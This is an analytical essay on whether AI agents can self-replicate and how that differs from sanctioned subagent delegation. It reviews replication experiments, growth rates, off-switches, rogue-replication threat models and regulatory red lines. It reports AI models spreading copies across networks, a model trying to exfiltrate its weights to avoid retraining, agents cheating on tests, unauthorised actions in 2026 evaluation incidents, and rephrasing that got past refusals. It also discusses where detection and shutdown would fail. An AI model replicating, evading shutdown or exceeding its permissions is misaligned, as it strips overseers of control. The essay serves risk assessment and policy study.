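Anthropic tested whether an AI agent could spread across a closed network of eight cloud computers configured to behave like Android devices. The researchers placed the agent on one computer and told it to find the others, copy itself to them and get a working model running on each. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials. It was the only open-weight model tested that completed every step. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps separately but made mistakes when doing them in sequence.

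GLM-5.2 is larger than the models that Zhou and Freeman expect to spread this way. Its result shows that a current open-weight model can plan and carry out the process, but not that a model small enough to run on a television box can.

Small models did better when they could learn from earlier copies. Anthropic let each generation leave notes for the next on how to get a model running on a device. The success rate on this setup task was 45% in the first generation and rose as high as 84% in later ones. The weights didn't change, so the improvement came from the notes. Of the results in these studies, this comes closest to the "adaptation" in autonomous replication and adaptation. It concerns only setup, though, and good setup notes wouldn't help a copy that couldn't reach the next device.

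#### The critics' replies

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the operating system Rocky Linux and heads the software company CIQ, argued that Anthropic had "engineered" the experiment to succeed. Nolan reports three of Kurtzer's reasons: Anthropic's testing software launched the AI programs, the programs had explicit instructions to spread, and the researchers had deliberately left the target machines accessible without a password.

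The open access is the most serious of these. Palisade's agents had to find and use a flaw, while Anthropic's could connect without one. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) also describes the tests as simplified, with some security steps removed. Anthropic doesn't dispute this. According to Saxton, Zhou and Freeman call their results an upper bound for that reason. Many cheap devices have poor security, but the test can't show how many a model could enter.

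Someone or something has to launch the first copy in any experiment, and a criminal could do the same. But if the testing software also launched later copies, the models skipped a step that a real replicator would have to manage. Palisade's results suggest that this step can be difficult, since Qwen3.5-122B rarely completed a run in which its subagent had to launch the next agent. As in Palisade's study, the models were told to spread, which leaves open whether they would do so on their own initiative but doesn't count against their ability.

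Other commentators questioned how new the danger is. Worms have spread between computers for decades without AI, and Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, judged the threat "less novel than it seems".

Kurtzer's broadest complaint was that the experiment had "failed to demonstrate the headline". No small model completed the process, and Zhou and Freeman acknowledge that they "don't yet have a full rogue replicator". They forecast that a small open-weight model would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if such models kept improving at the rate they had measured. But that would only mean matching its performance on machines with no password. To spread through people's homes, a small model would also have to get into devices without the open access that Anthropic's test provided, and run fast enough on them to repeat the process.

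## Which skills the two share

In the replication tests, models explored an unfamiliar system, made a plan, installed software, checked whether it ran and tried something else when it didn't. Anyone who uses a coding agent would recognize much of this. Commercial products already use most of the same planning skills, but mainly in long ordinary tasks. Delegating to subagents accounts for only a small part of that planning.

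### Sorting the RepliBench tests

In its announcement of RepliBench, the AI Security Institute names five of the benchmark's 20 task families and briefly describes four other tasks. In the abstract on its website, it mentions one more, writing programs that spread themselves. The table sorts these ten tests by the kind of commercial work that already includes most of the same steps. A test counts as delegation if it mostly involves starting, briefing and supervising other instances. It counts as other agent work if a customer might ordinarily ask an agent to do most of its steps, as with renting a server. The grouping is a matter of judgement and does not come from the Institute.

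| RepliBench test | Exercised by | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive Replication: install copies across a network, each able to do the same | Other agent work (arguable) | Most steps are installing a model server and an agent program |
| Command & Control: build a system for directing many machines | Other agent work (arguable) | Companies manage their own servers with similar software |
| Choosing and starting cloud servers | Other agent work | This is routine cloud administration |
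| Setting up an agent that keeps running | Other agent work | The same methods keep a website running |
| Creating a Bitcoin wallet and making a payment | Other agent work | The payment software is well documented |
| AWS Signup: open a cloud account, with email and text-message checks | Other agent work (arguable) | Agents fill in web forms, but customers usually have an account already |
| Persuading simulated people to give money | Neither (arguable) | Coding agents don't ask for money, though a sales agent might |
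| Writing programs that spread themselves | Neither (arguable) | Ordinary installers copy software only to machines on a list |
| Weight Exfiltration: move protected weights to another server | Neither (arguable) | Moving large files is routine, but getting past the protection isn't |
| Pass KYC Check: fool an identity check with a fabricated ID | Neither | No legitimate customer asks for this |

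None of the ten tests is mainly delegation. Six are other agent work and four are neither.

Recursive Replication is the test closest to delegation, because the first agent has to pass on the task in a form the copy can carry out. Command & Control might also qualify, since an orchestrator also directs many workers, although the test requires the model to build such a system, not run one. Moving both to delegation would raise its count from zero to two, and the products would still exercise six tests in all.

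Opening a cloud account is the weakest match of the six, because its checks are meant to tie the account to a person, and a customer who already has an account never needs an agent to get past them. Without it, the products exercise five of the ten tests. A more generous sorting would add three tests to the original six, for a total of nine, because sales agents ask people for money, an installer shares much of its code with a program that spreads itself, and the easiest versions of Weight Exfiltration have little protection to get past.

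The products therefore use the skills measured by between five and nine of these ten tests, and delegation accounts for at most two of those tests. The Institute picked the ten as illustrations, so the proportions may not hold across all 20 families. They also depend on what counts as a copy, since an agent that buys inference from a vendor could skip Weight Exfiltration.

The tests also vary widely in difficulty. In 2025, models struggled most with passing identity checks, getting past realistic protection on model weights, and keeping agents running. Customers have no ordinary reason to ask for the first two, but keeping an agent running is normal server administration, so vendors have a commercial reason to make their models better at it.

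### Planning that carries over

The plan for replication is fairly short. 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事*, a Chinese news report on Anthropic's study of cheap devices, divides the process into four steps: find a machine, get permission to run programs on it, set up inference, and continue from there. Cursor's planners had a much larger planning problem, because they had to split an 835-page manual into jobs for a swarm of workers. The individual steps of replication may well be harder than a Cursor worker's jobs, but current products are well able to identify those steps and put them in order.

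A copy on a new machine also starts with an empty conversation, like a subagent. In the library example, leaving the evening returns out of the brief would have made Explore's search slower. If a replicating model forgets to tell its copy where the weights are, there may be no further copies. Something like this happened in Palisade's tests, where Air and colleagues report that the largest open-weight model tested, Qwen3.5-122B, gained full control of the target in 30 runs. It started a subagent to do the copying in only 15 of those runs, and three of those subagents never found the model's files.

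Briefing a copy can also be trivial. In Palisade's four-server chain, each agent could pass on the original prompt word for word, because the addresses had been prepared so that the same prompt worked for every target. Outside a test, a copy would probably need a brief suited to its own environment.

Agents can make up for some of the missing memory by leaving notes. The instances that wrote Anthropic's C compiler recorded failed approaches for later sessions, and passing notes between generations nearly doubled small models' success rate at setting up inference on unfamiliar devices. Coding experiments suggest that a successor can do well with little information from its predecessor. When Zhang and two colleagues restarted a long job on a file-comparison tool, the new sessions had only the code, the manual and their predecessor's notes. Within half an hour, they passed 10 to 20 more hidden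 tests. After six hours, the session that kept its conversation was still passing the same tests as before.

The parent then has to make sure its copy works. Claude Opus 4.5 started a model server on the target in 26 of Palisade's runs, but only 6 of those servers answered a request. If its started servers had worked as often as Opus 4.6's did, it would have succeeded in about 60% of its runs instead of 16%. Some of these failures may have come from time limits rather than poor checking, but a simple test can reveal that a started server isn't answering.

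A related weakness of coding agents that work alone is that they often stop as soon as their own checks pass. Zhang and colleagues found that teams checked more. On hard tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol typically compared its program with the original 19 times when it worked alone and 56 times with subagents. A replicating model needs simpler checks, because it only has to find out whether the copy responds and can repeat the process.

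### Joining the steps

Replication and long commercial tasks both require a model to complete many steps without leaving a serious mistake uncorrected. One successful copy in the second Fudan study took 32 steps. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time, and can't recover from errors, would complete all 32 steps only 19% of the time. At 99% per step, it would succeed 72% of the time. A small improvement in reliability, or in noticing and repairing errors, therefore makes a model much more likely to finish a long task.

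This helps explain why the small models Zhou and Freeman tested failed to combine steps they could do individually. They lacked the reliability to complete a sequence more than they lacked any particular knowledge.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a similar gap. Its agents had to keep a service running on a cluster, a group of machines under common management, while something repeatedly shut parts of it down. To succeed, an agent often had to set up a new, independent deployment elsewhere in the cluster. Qwen2.5 72B made copies in 80% of its runs and Mistral Small 3.1 made them in every run, yet neither model completed the task. They could copy the service but didn't put the copies where they would survive. Both models are old, so the result is better evidence of which part is difficult than of what current models can do.

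Long commercial tasks exercise this ability constantly, with or without subagents. According to AISI, the best models of late 2023 completed fewer than 5% of software tasks that take a person at least an hour, and by mid-2025 they completed more than 40%. Scores on AISI's self-replication tests also rose steeply over roughly the same period. *SOCK*, a benchmark for self-replication (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025), cites a similar pattern in the second Fudan study, where generally stronger models got further through the replication task. A shared ability would produce these patterns, but models improved at almost everything in those years, so the trends are only weak evidence that skill at commercial work raised the replication scores.

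Subagents are one way to make a long sequence of steps manageable, and the open-weight models Palisade tested used them for that reason. Even so, when runs failed after the handoff, it was usually because the context window filled up or the transfer took too long. The Claude and GPT models worked without subagents, so at least for them, replication on simple targets didn't require delegation.

### What the harness supplies

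Claude only has to write a brief to start a subagent, because Anthropic's software and servers supply the running model and the message channel. A model that replicates on its own has to find a machine, run the model on it and, if the copies need to communicate, set up a channel between them. The fact that a model delegates smoothly inside a product is therefore no evidence that it can do any of these things.

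*SOCK*, by Raizada and colleagues, sorts self-replication into levels. At the lowest level, an agent copies its own code within a folder. At the next levels, it starts a new process on the same computer and then copies itself to a neighbouring container. At higher levels, it moves to remote machines and spreads through a network. A coding agent that opens a second session from the command line has already reached the level of starting a process. None of the benchmark's five tasks requires the agent to move any weights, so an agent could pass them all while its model stayed on a vendor's servers.

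The *SOCK* scores are hard to interpret. Eight models tried five tasks once each, and 26 of the 40 attempts succeeded. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed all five and GPT-5 only two, although tasks such as scheduling a script to run at intervals should have been easy for both.

Even the end-to-end tests leave some of the work to the researchers. 华尔街见闻 reports that GLM-5.2 installed a separate model, with 8 billion parameters, on Anthropic's eight machines. According to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), critics object that the controlling model ran elsewhere, so the experiments did not show self-replication. On that account, GLM-5.2 acted much like an orchestrator, running on a service that other people maintained and placing a weaker model on each machine. This took planning, but it did not show that an installed model could take over the planning.

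#### How much coordination a replicator needs

Raizada and colleagues argue that any chain longer than one copy needs coordination, including ways for the copies to communicate and make decisions together. They expect disagreements between copies to reduce how long the agents survive. Their benchmark stops after one copy, so it doesn't test this. Palisade's results suggest that coordination isn't needed, because after the transfer each copy had its own weights, inference software and harness, and needed nothing more from its parent. Ordinary computer worms also spread without coordinating with each other.

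Poor coordination would probably slow a replicator but not stop it. Suppose every copy tries to infect one device every three days. If every attempt succeeds, a single copy becomes 1,024 in 30 days. If the copies never communicate and waste half their attempts on devices that another copy already has, the total is about 58. This second figure overstates the early losses, because few devices are taken at first.

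Coordination matters more when copies need the same resource. Three instances of one Claude model worked against each other when Anthropic gave them conflicting jobs on a shared machine, and copies competing for the same server or bank balance might do the same. A model split across 15 television boxes also needs constant communication between the boxes, but the inference software handles that without the model having to coordinate it.

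Commercial products have developed coordination between agents further than a simple replicator would need to. They use shared design documents and reviewers, and have to deal with merge conflicts, because many agents are working on one piece of software. Independent copies have no joint product to keep consistent.

#### Inference, money and persistence

The strongest argument against a large overlap is that replication requires steps that delegation doesn't. Qwen3.6-27B, Palisade's best open-weight model, had little trouble with the handoff. After it gained control of the target, it started a subagent in 27 of 28 runs, and all 27 subagents copied the weights. Eleven of them then failed to get the model server running. Better instructions might have prevented some of these failures, but setting up inference means installing software on particular hardware. Developers who run open-weight models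 already give coding agents that kind of work, so products can use this skill without using subagents.

Paying for computing is different, because the user pays for a subagent. Air and colleagues put the price of a server that can run Qwen3.6-27B at $1 to $2 an hour. A copy that rented one would need $720 to $1,440 every 30 days, as would each copy it made. An orchestrator may learn to stay within a budget by delegating, but it doesn't have to earn the money. An agent that runs on other people's machines doesn't have to pay for computing, but it does have to keep the owners from noticing it.

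Most subagents are designed to finish a limited job, report and stop, rather than to persist. Moonshot's delegation training gives the orchestrator no reason to start anything that lasts for months. Long-running commercial agents come closer to persistence, but their operators pay the bills, restore failed machines and want to be able to switch them off.

### Use and training

Running a language model doesn't change its weights, so the model doesn't get better at delegating with practice, as a person usually does. The thousandth subagent that Claude starts in a long session comes from the same weights as the first. When a model uses a skill in a product, this shows that it already has the skill but doesn't strengthen it.

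The text around the weights can change in the meantime, as when a project's standing instructions become more useful or Anthropic's small models leave notes for their successors. These gains depend on the text, so a copy that took the weights to a new machine without the notes would presumably return to the first generation's success rate.

Records of a model's use become training data when someone uses them to adjust the weights and make the successful behaviour more likely. *Kimi K2.5* describes this for tasks with images. Moonshot extracted attempts from one round of reinforcement learning and used them as training examples, which gave later rounds a better starting point. A vendor could do the same with records of successful delegation. Any improvement would then be in the weights, and so in every copy of them.

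Moonshot's delegation training changes the orchestrator's weights, so it could in principle make Kimi better at replication. There is reason to expect some effect, because the tasks reward recognising which parts of a job are independent and which will take longest, and some involve downloading large numbers of files. But Kimi creates subagents with a tool that always works, and they run on machines that Moonshot provides. Kimi can therefore earn the full reward without installing a model or dealing with a server that refuses a connection.

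Reinforcement learning sometimes improves abilities outside the tasks it uses. After Moonshot trained Kimi on visual tasks, its scores also rose on three text-only tests. It went from 84.7% to 86.4% on MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects, from 84.3% to 86.4% on GPQA-Diamond, which has difficult science questions, and from 56.7% to 58.9% on LongBench v2, which uses long documents. These gains are modest, and they are between related kinds of question answering. They make it plausible that training a model to delegate also improves its ability to replicate, but they don't show by how much.

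Moonshot doesn't report a before-and-after comparison of this kind for delegation training, and neither do the replication studies by AISI, Fudan, Palisade and Anthropic. Palisade's results for successive versions of Qwen can't substitute for one, because a new version differs from the old one in many ways at once. A comparison between Kimi K2.5 and its predecessor would have the same problem, since Moonshot added vision and much else along with the swarm.

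### An experiment to measure transfer

In a proper test, researchers would train two models from the same saved version of an open-weight model that can use tools but has had no delegation training. The delegating model would get a tool for starting subagents and rewards like Moonshot's. The solo model would work on the same tasks with the same amount of computing, but without that tool. Researchers need the solo model because extra practice at long tasks might improve replication by itself. If they compared the delegating model only with the untrained starting version, they would wrongly credit that improvement to delegation.

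Both models and the starting version would then attempt the same replication tasks in a closed network, once with a subagent tool and once without, using the same harness, prompt, and time and token limits. If the delegating model did better only with the tool, it would have learned to use subagents. If it also did better without the tool, that would mean the training had improved its planning more generally.

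The researchers should also test each stage on its own. *ResearchFlow-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that carry out scientific research, does this by starting the system at each stage with correct results for the earlier stages, taken from a published paper. It also includes end-to-end runs, in which the system has to build on its own earlier work, including any errors. To test the stages of replication separately, the researchers would start each one on a machine that they had prepared correctly up to that point.

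Comparing a model's results on separate stages with its results on the whole task would show how well it joins the stages. Suppose a solo model and a model trained to delegate both succeed 80% of the time at each of four stages. If nothing went wrong between stages, each would complete the whole task about 41% of the time. If the solo model completed it only 20% of the time and the delegating model 35%, the delegation training would have helped the model join the stages, since both models scored the same on the separate stages.

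Chance could easily hide a difference of that size. By the usual statistical standard, detecting a rise from 20% to 35% with 80% probability takes about 140 runs per model. Palisade had 25 to 48 usable runs for all but one of its models. Training results also vary by chance, so the researchers would ideally train each kind of model several times, which would be the most expensive part.

They would have to record refusals separately, because the training might change a model's willingness as well as its ability. Refusal rates already vary widely. Qwen3.5-122B refused 62% of the time in the first round of Palisade's tests, never in the second and 78% in the third.

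Testing the models on an ordinary task of similar length, such as installing a database on the same network of machines, would help to interpret the result. If delegation training raised the scores on both tasks equally, it would have made the model better at system administration, and better at replication as a consequence. A larger gain on replication would suggest a more specific link, perhaps through practice in giving instructions to other instances. If the solo model improved as much as the delegating one, the concern would apply to training on long tasks in general, which every major developer does.

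Moonshot could run this experiment most easily, because it presumably still has versions of Kimi from before the delegation training. Outside researchers could start from another open-weight model and apply Moonshot's published method, but they would have to pay for both rounds of training.

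## Whether permission is the only difference

An agent's permission covers its tools, machines, credentials, budget and running time. When the programmer asked Claude to repair the library's overdue notices, these were the tools in Claude Code, one laptop, the passwords and keys stored on it, a paid plan and the length of the session. An operator can extend any of the five without changing the model.

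Some limits on an agent are barriers that block an action, and others are rules that the model is expected to follow. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government, note that a harness can include approval checkpoints, which govern how much an agent can do on its own. A checkpoint is a barrier, because the harness won't run a command until someone approves it. An instruction in CLAUDE.md to leave the payment system alone is a rule, and it works only if Claude follows it. Removing a rule changes only what an agent is supposed to do, while removing a barrier changes what it can do.

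### A hosted model with its limits lifted

Suppose the programmer first turns off the approval prompts and lets Claude run any command. Claude can now install software and open more Claude Code sessions, each with its own allowance of subagents. The sessions and their subagents all run on the laptop, though, and end when it shuts down.

More machines would fix that. If the library lends Claude ten servers, Claude can install a harness on each, but the sessions still need an account to use the model. On servers with suitable processors, Claude could instead install an open-weight model such as Qwen, as Opus 4.6 did in Palisade's tests, but those servers would then be running that model rather than Claude.

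The sessions on all ten servers can use Claude with the key to the library's Anthropic account. The library can also hand over the passwords to its own systems, but it has no login to give for the computers where Anthropic keeps the weights.

An unlimited budget pays for more servers and inference. Without a limit on running time, Claude can restart finished sessions with a short script, as Carlini did for the C compiler. Hundreds of instances could then work for months without anyone at the library checking on them.

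The library has now given Claude everything it can, but Claude still doesn't hold its own weights. Every instance sends requests to servers that Anthropic controls, where the inference for each step of its work happens. If Anthropic stops processing these requests, all the instances stop at once, without anyone having to find the machines their harnesses run on. The library can't change this by granting more permission.

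The off switch would be harder to use if the instances had accounts in different names, or keys stolen from other customers. Anthropic would then have to work out which requests came from them or cut off everyone. But it would be searching its own records, which is much easier than searching the world's computers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that monitoring requests and shutting down servers become ineffective once a model can replicate reliably, though both still work against a model that depends on its vendor.

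#### If the vendor gave permission too

Anthropic could in principle let Claude read its own weights, but Claude would still need somewhere to run them. Nolan reports that some of the largest models are thought to have more than 5 trillion parameters. At one byte each, 5 trillion parameters would fill 5,000 gigabytes, which would take about 11 hours to send over a connection of one gigabit per second. Just holding the weights would take 63 data-centre processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Renting those processors for 30 days would cost between $113,000 and $181,000 at the prices Air and colleagues give.

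A model that could pay for dozens of processors would still have to install itself across them, which is harder than anything in Palisade's tests. So even with permission, the largest models would still need money and probably more ability to replicate autonomously.

Air and colleagues mention that a model could get around the problem by using cheaper inference software, training a smaller model on its own outputs, or handing its work to a different model. In the last two cases, the model left running would not be a copy of the original.

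An agent might also replicate without copying its model's weights. Programs like OpenClaw keep an agent's instructions and notes in a few text files, which take seconds to copy to another machine. If one vendor cut off the agent, it could continue from a copy of those files using another vendor's model or an open-weight one, so no single vendor can stop such an agent. It would still need to find someone to sell it inference, and its skill would change whenever it switched models.

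The hosted case also looks different inside the company that trained the model, because that company owns both the weights and the servers. Read access to the weights is an ordinary permission there, and someone could grant it to an agent by mistake. In 2026, METR examined whether agents inside such companies could start "rogue deployments", meaning instances running outside the company's control.

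### An open-weight model on its owner's servers

Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot trained to delegate, is in a very different position if a company runs it as a coding agent on its own servers, because the 595 gigabytes of weights are already on the company's disks. A second server with eight 80-gigabyte processors has 640 gigabytes of memory, just enough to hold the weights, and copying them there takes about 80 minutes at one gigabit per second.

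Starting a second copy is routine deployment. If too many employees use Kimi in the morning, an administrator might start another copy to share the requests, and could ask Kimi to do it. Kimi would need permission to run commands, a login for the second server and enough time. The company would pay for the electricity. If Kimi did what the administrator asked, it would have replicated by any technical measure.

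*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* tests replication with much the same job, balancing the load on an inference service. The report counts it as self-replication when an agent makes a complete copy of itself without human supervision, and treats unauthorised spreading as a more worrying form. The same commands could therefore be maintenance or a security incident, depending on whether the agent was authorised to copy itself to that server.

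#### What remains once the agent has access

Palisade's figures give a rough idea of how much an agent's ability matters once lack of permission is no longer an obstacle. An agent that had gained full control of the target had a machine with the right processors, administrator rights and a set of weights to copy, which is roughly what an owner would provide. The table counts only the runs in which the agent gained that control. The Claude models were copying Qwen's weights rather than their own.

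| Model | Runs with full control | Working copies | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 | 29 | 83% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 9 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 25 | 4 | 16% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 30 | 9 | 30% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 28 | 16 | 57% |

Permission was not the only obstacle for most of these models, because they failed more often than not even when they had access. For Opus 4.6, it was nearly the only obstacle, at least on this narrow task. Some of the failures came from transfers that ran out of time, and an owner could have allowed more. Palisade didn't test Kimi, whose weights are five times as large as those of the biggest Qwen. Models have also improved since the spring, so current ones would probably succeed more often.

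#### Whose permission it is

The company can let Kimi use every server it owns. When those are full, the next copy needs someone else's machine, which the company has no authority to offer. Kimi would have to rent the machine, which takes an income, or break into it, which takes skill that the company's permission doesn't supply.

Reid and colleagues make a similar distinction for groups of agents. Under "singular governance", one organisation governs all the agents and can reach each of them. In open environments, agents use public infrastructure that no central authority governs. Kimi's copies move from singular governance to an open environment when they leave the company's servers. Until then, the company can switch them all off, but Moonshot can't.

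An operator's permission is a poor test of whether replication is dangerous. A criminal who releases a self-copying agent permits everything it does, and the agent obeys the criminal at every step. Only the owners of the infected machines have not consented.

### How fast each can grow

Subagents can multiply much faster than replicating models, at first. Suppose every instance starts three others, down to five layers below the first, which is the greatest depth OpenClaw allows. With b children per instance and d layers, the tree holds

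`(b^(d+1) − 1) / (b − 1) = (3^6 − 1) / (3 − 1) = 364`

instances, including the first. The bottom layer accounts for 243 of them. Opening a conversation takes moments, so the whole tree could be running within minutes if the account allowed it. It then stops growing at the bottom layer and ends with its session.

Each copy of a replicating model can do whatever the first one did, so there is no last layer. If the model doubles every three days, in line with the estimate by Zhou and Freeman, it has 2^(t/3) copies after t days. It overtakes the tree on day 26, reaches 1,024 copies on day 30 and has more than a million after 60 days.

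This assumes that the copies keep finding machines and never lose any. In the last three days of the month alone, they would need 512 new ones. The growth also depends heavily on how many copies people remove. If every copy makes another one every three days, and owners then remove a share p of the total, the expected number after 30 days is (2(1 − p))^10:

| Share removed every three days | Expected copies after 30 days |
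|---|---|
| None | 1,024 |
| 10% | 357 |
| 25% | 58 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 60% | 0.1 |

Defenders can stop the growth without finding every copy if they keep removing copies as fast as new ones appear, which here means half of them every three days. If they stopped with a few copies left, the growth would start again.

Data-centre hardware could make replication much faster. Air and colleagues found that a successful copy took 30 to 60 minutes, and they cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion. If the number of copies doubled every hour, there would be 1,024 after ten hours. But the model would need 1,023 more servers, each with suitable processors and a flaw it could exploit. Air and colleagues didn't test the search for such servers, which they think is probably the main bottleneck.

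Success rates matter too. Qwen3.5-122B had a 9% success rate in the second round of Palisade's chain. At that rate, a copy needs about 11 attempts on average to replace itself once.

### Whether a model would exceed its permissions

A model that could replicate might never try. Propensity, unlike ability, can be high in a weak model and low in a strong one.

Training gives models some reason to exceed their limits. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* argues that developers reward models for solving problems by any means available, or at least for convincing people that they have. In METR's hardest tests, agents routinely tried to cheat, often in elaborate ways. Cheating on a task is very different from replication, but copying could also help with some tasks. An agent assigned to keep a service running might copy itself somewhere its operator hadn't approved.

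There is also an older theoretical argument, which Air and colleagues trace to Stephen Omohundro's 2008 paper *The Basic AI Drives*. An agent with a long-term goal is more likely to achieve it if the agent survives, controls more resources and avoids shutdown. Developers now train models for increasingly long tasks, so if the argument is right, attempts at self-preservation will become more common.

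Experiments have produced such attempts, mostly in situations designed to provoke them. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents describing plans to retrain it to comply with harmful requests. When a test gave it the opportunity, the model tried to take its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. This is strong evidence that circumstances can change how likely a model is to make such an attempt, but it doesn't show how often a model would do so in ordinary work. AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts by the end of 2025.

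Models sometimes refuse because they lack authorisation. Qwen often turned down Palisade's request as unauthorised access, but not consistently, and describing the same task differently could avoid the refusals. Anyone who has a copy of an open-weight model can also remove its safety training by training it further. The reliability of a rule against copying therefore depends, for Kimi on a private server, on the person who runs the server.

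#### The incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AISI's *Incident Report* and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that models under test had acted against real outside organisations without authorisation. OpenAI disclosed a similar case. The incidents at AISI and Anthropic were not self-replication. AISI found no attempt to break out of its sandbox, and Anthropic found that Claude had not taken its own weights.

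Each boundary had a different weakness. Anthropic stated in its prompts that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. AISI had allowed access on purpose and relied on the models to use it only for their task. OpenAI's models got out of an isolated environment through a previously unknown flaw. A boundary that exists only in the instructions is therefore a weak safeguard, and even a technical barrier works only if the model isn't capable of defeating it.

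AISI concluded that good containment shouldn't depend on a model choosing not to test its limits. Anthropic added in a later assessment that secure infrastructure can only be one of several layers of protection, and that Claude should behave well when the others fail. The two conclusions are compatible because permission boundaries and good behaviour each limit the damage when the other fails.

Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond the tasks they were given. It blamed recklessness and a tendency to explain away evidence that the targets were real. This makes the incidents more relevant to replication in one respect, because a difficult task could lead a model to exceed its permissions even if it had no wish to survive. When Anthropic recreated part of one incident in a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about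 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about applying those figures outside a simulation.

### Rogue replication

METR named the "rogue replication" threat model in 2024. It concerns autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown, and whose copies have to support themselves. A copy that merely exists without approval doesn't fit this description. If Kimi made an unauthorised copy on a company server and an administrator deleted it the next morning, Kimi would have acted without permission, but the copy would hardly amount to a rogue population.

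An agent that rents its computers needs each copy to earn more than it costs. A server for Qwen3.6-27B costs $24 to $48 a day, so a copy that earned $60 a day online could pay for its own server and save towards another. A population of 1,024 would owe between about $25,000 and $49,000 every day, and it would also need providers to keep its accounts open. None of the replication tests by Fudan, Palisade or Anthropic required a model to earn the money for its next server.

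Hacked machines cost nothing, but the experts in Live Science expected the transfer of the weights to attract attention. Air and colleagues reply that large transfers and busy processors are normal wherever people work with AI, and that their agents moved and installed the weights in several ways, which makes it harder to write one rule that catches them all. Both points seem right, but for different targets. A copy would be somewhat harder to notice on an AI company's servers, while a sudden transfer of 119 gigabytes should be easy to spot in an ordinary office if anyone is monitoring the network.

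The supply of suitable machines is currently the more serious limit. Only a small fraction of internet servers have the processors that Palisade's models need. Air and colleagues expect that to change as capable models shrink and more people buy the hardware. They note that both Qwen3.6 models already fit on the best consumer graphics cards. Household devices are far more numerous, but they can only run weaker models.

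In Anthropic's test on eight simulated devices, the model that directed the copying ran on a separate server because, according to The Dispute Index, the devices were too small for it. Switching off that server would have stopped the spread, much as a vendor can stop a hosted model's subagents. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor, still took the study as a reminder to watch for when models become able to replicate.

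*The AI Risk Spectrum* also raises the possibility that copies could evolve. Copies that hide better or earn more would outlast the others, so the population would become harder to remove over time. But selection requires differences between copies, and exact copies of the same weights have none. The differences would have to come from the notes and instructions that copies pass on, or from copies that retrain their own weights. Anthropic's small models did improve at setting up inference by passing on notes, but they did not have to evade defenders or pay bills.

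## How rules on self-replication treat sanctioned copies

Most proposals to restrict self-replication forbid only copying that no human has approved, so they should allow ordinary subagents. Whether they do depends on how they define "copy" and "approval", and on whether they restrict what a model does or what it is able to do.

### Red lines and EU law

In March 2024, scientists including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Geoffrey Hinton met in Beijing for the second International Dialogue on AI Safety (IDAIS). According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), they called for "red lines", limits that AI development should never cross. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* proposes that no AI should be "able to copy or improve itself" without "explicit human approval and assistance". The limit applies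 to exact copies and to new systems of similar or greater ability.

The word "and" means that a human has to help as well as agree. An ordinary subagent easily meets the requirement for help, because the vendor's software and servers do almost everything. Approval is less clear, because Claude can start a subagent that the user didn't ask for, under a default setting the user may never have seen. If "explicit" means approving each copy, and a new conversation counts as a copy, much everyday use of Claude Code would cross the line.

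The words "able to" go further because, read literally, they cover a model that could copy itself without help, even if it never did. Qwen3.6-27B came close to this in Palisade's four-server chain, although the researchers had prepared the targets. Claude Opus 4.6 is harder to classify because it installed Qwen, which is probably less capable than Claude and so would fall outside the wording.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a 2025 open letter, urged governments to agree on international limits by the end of 2026. According to the encyclopedia article *Global call for AI red lines*, the letter suggests some limits, including one on autonomous replication, but doesn't demand particular ones. *'Red Lines' call to regulate AI could complicate enterprise compliance* quotes the campaign's wording, which would prohibit deploying systems capable of "replicating or significantly improving themselves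 without explicit human authorization". This wording drops the requirement for human help and applies to deployment.

The campaign also suggests banning the development of systems that people can't immediately shut down after losing control of them. This rule separates subagents from replicators more clearly than the wording about copying does. Anthropic can stop all of Claude's subagents by refusing their requests, whether or not anyone approved the subagents, but nobody could stop weights spreading across other people's machines that way.

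Recital 110 of the EU's AI Act, as published online by the European Commission, lists "risks from models of making copies of themselves" among the dangers of general-purpose models, without mentioning whether the copying is permitted. Recitals are explanatory paragraphs that help courts interpret a law but create no duties. The Act's duties fall on companies that provide models with "systemic risk", meaning possible harm on a large scale. According to Recital 114, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, these companies should test their models, identify and reduce the risks, and ensure adequate cybersecurity. The European Commission notes that the Act has no separate category for agents, so the rules for models and AI systems apply to them too.

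Companies can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they meet these duties. The code lists self-replication as a possible cause of a loss of control. Signatories promise to set criteria for acceptable risk, judge their models against them, and decide on that basis whether to go ahead, but they don't promise to prevent copying.

The table shows how these texts apply to a Claude Code subagent, a copy of Kimi that its owner requested on a second server, and a copy of Kimi that nobody approved.

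| Text | Claude Code subagent | Kimi copy the owner requested | Kimi copy nobody approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS red line | Allowed, if a default setting counts as explicit approval | Allowed, because the owner agreed and supplied the server | Prohibited |
| Global Call's suggestion | Allowed on the same condition | Allowed | Prohibited |
| EU recital and code | Irrelevant, unless a new conversation counts as a copy | Part of the risk to assess, despite the approval | Part of the risk to assess |

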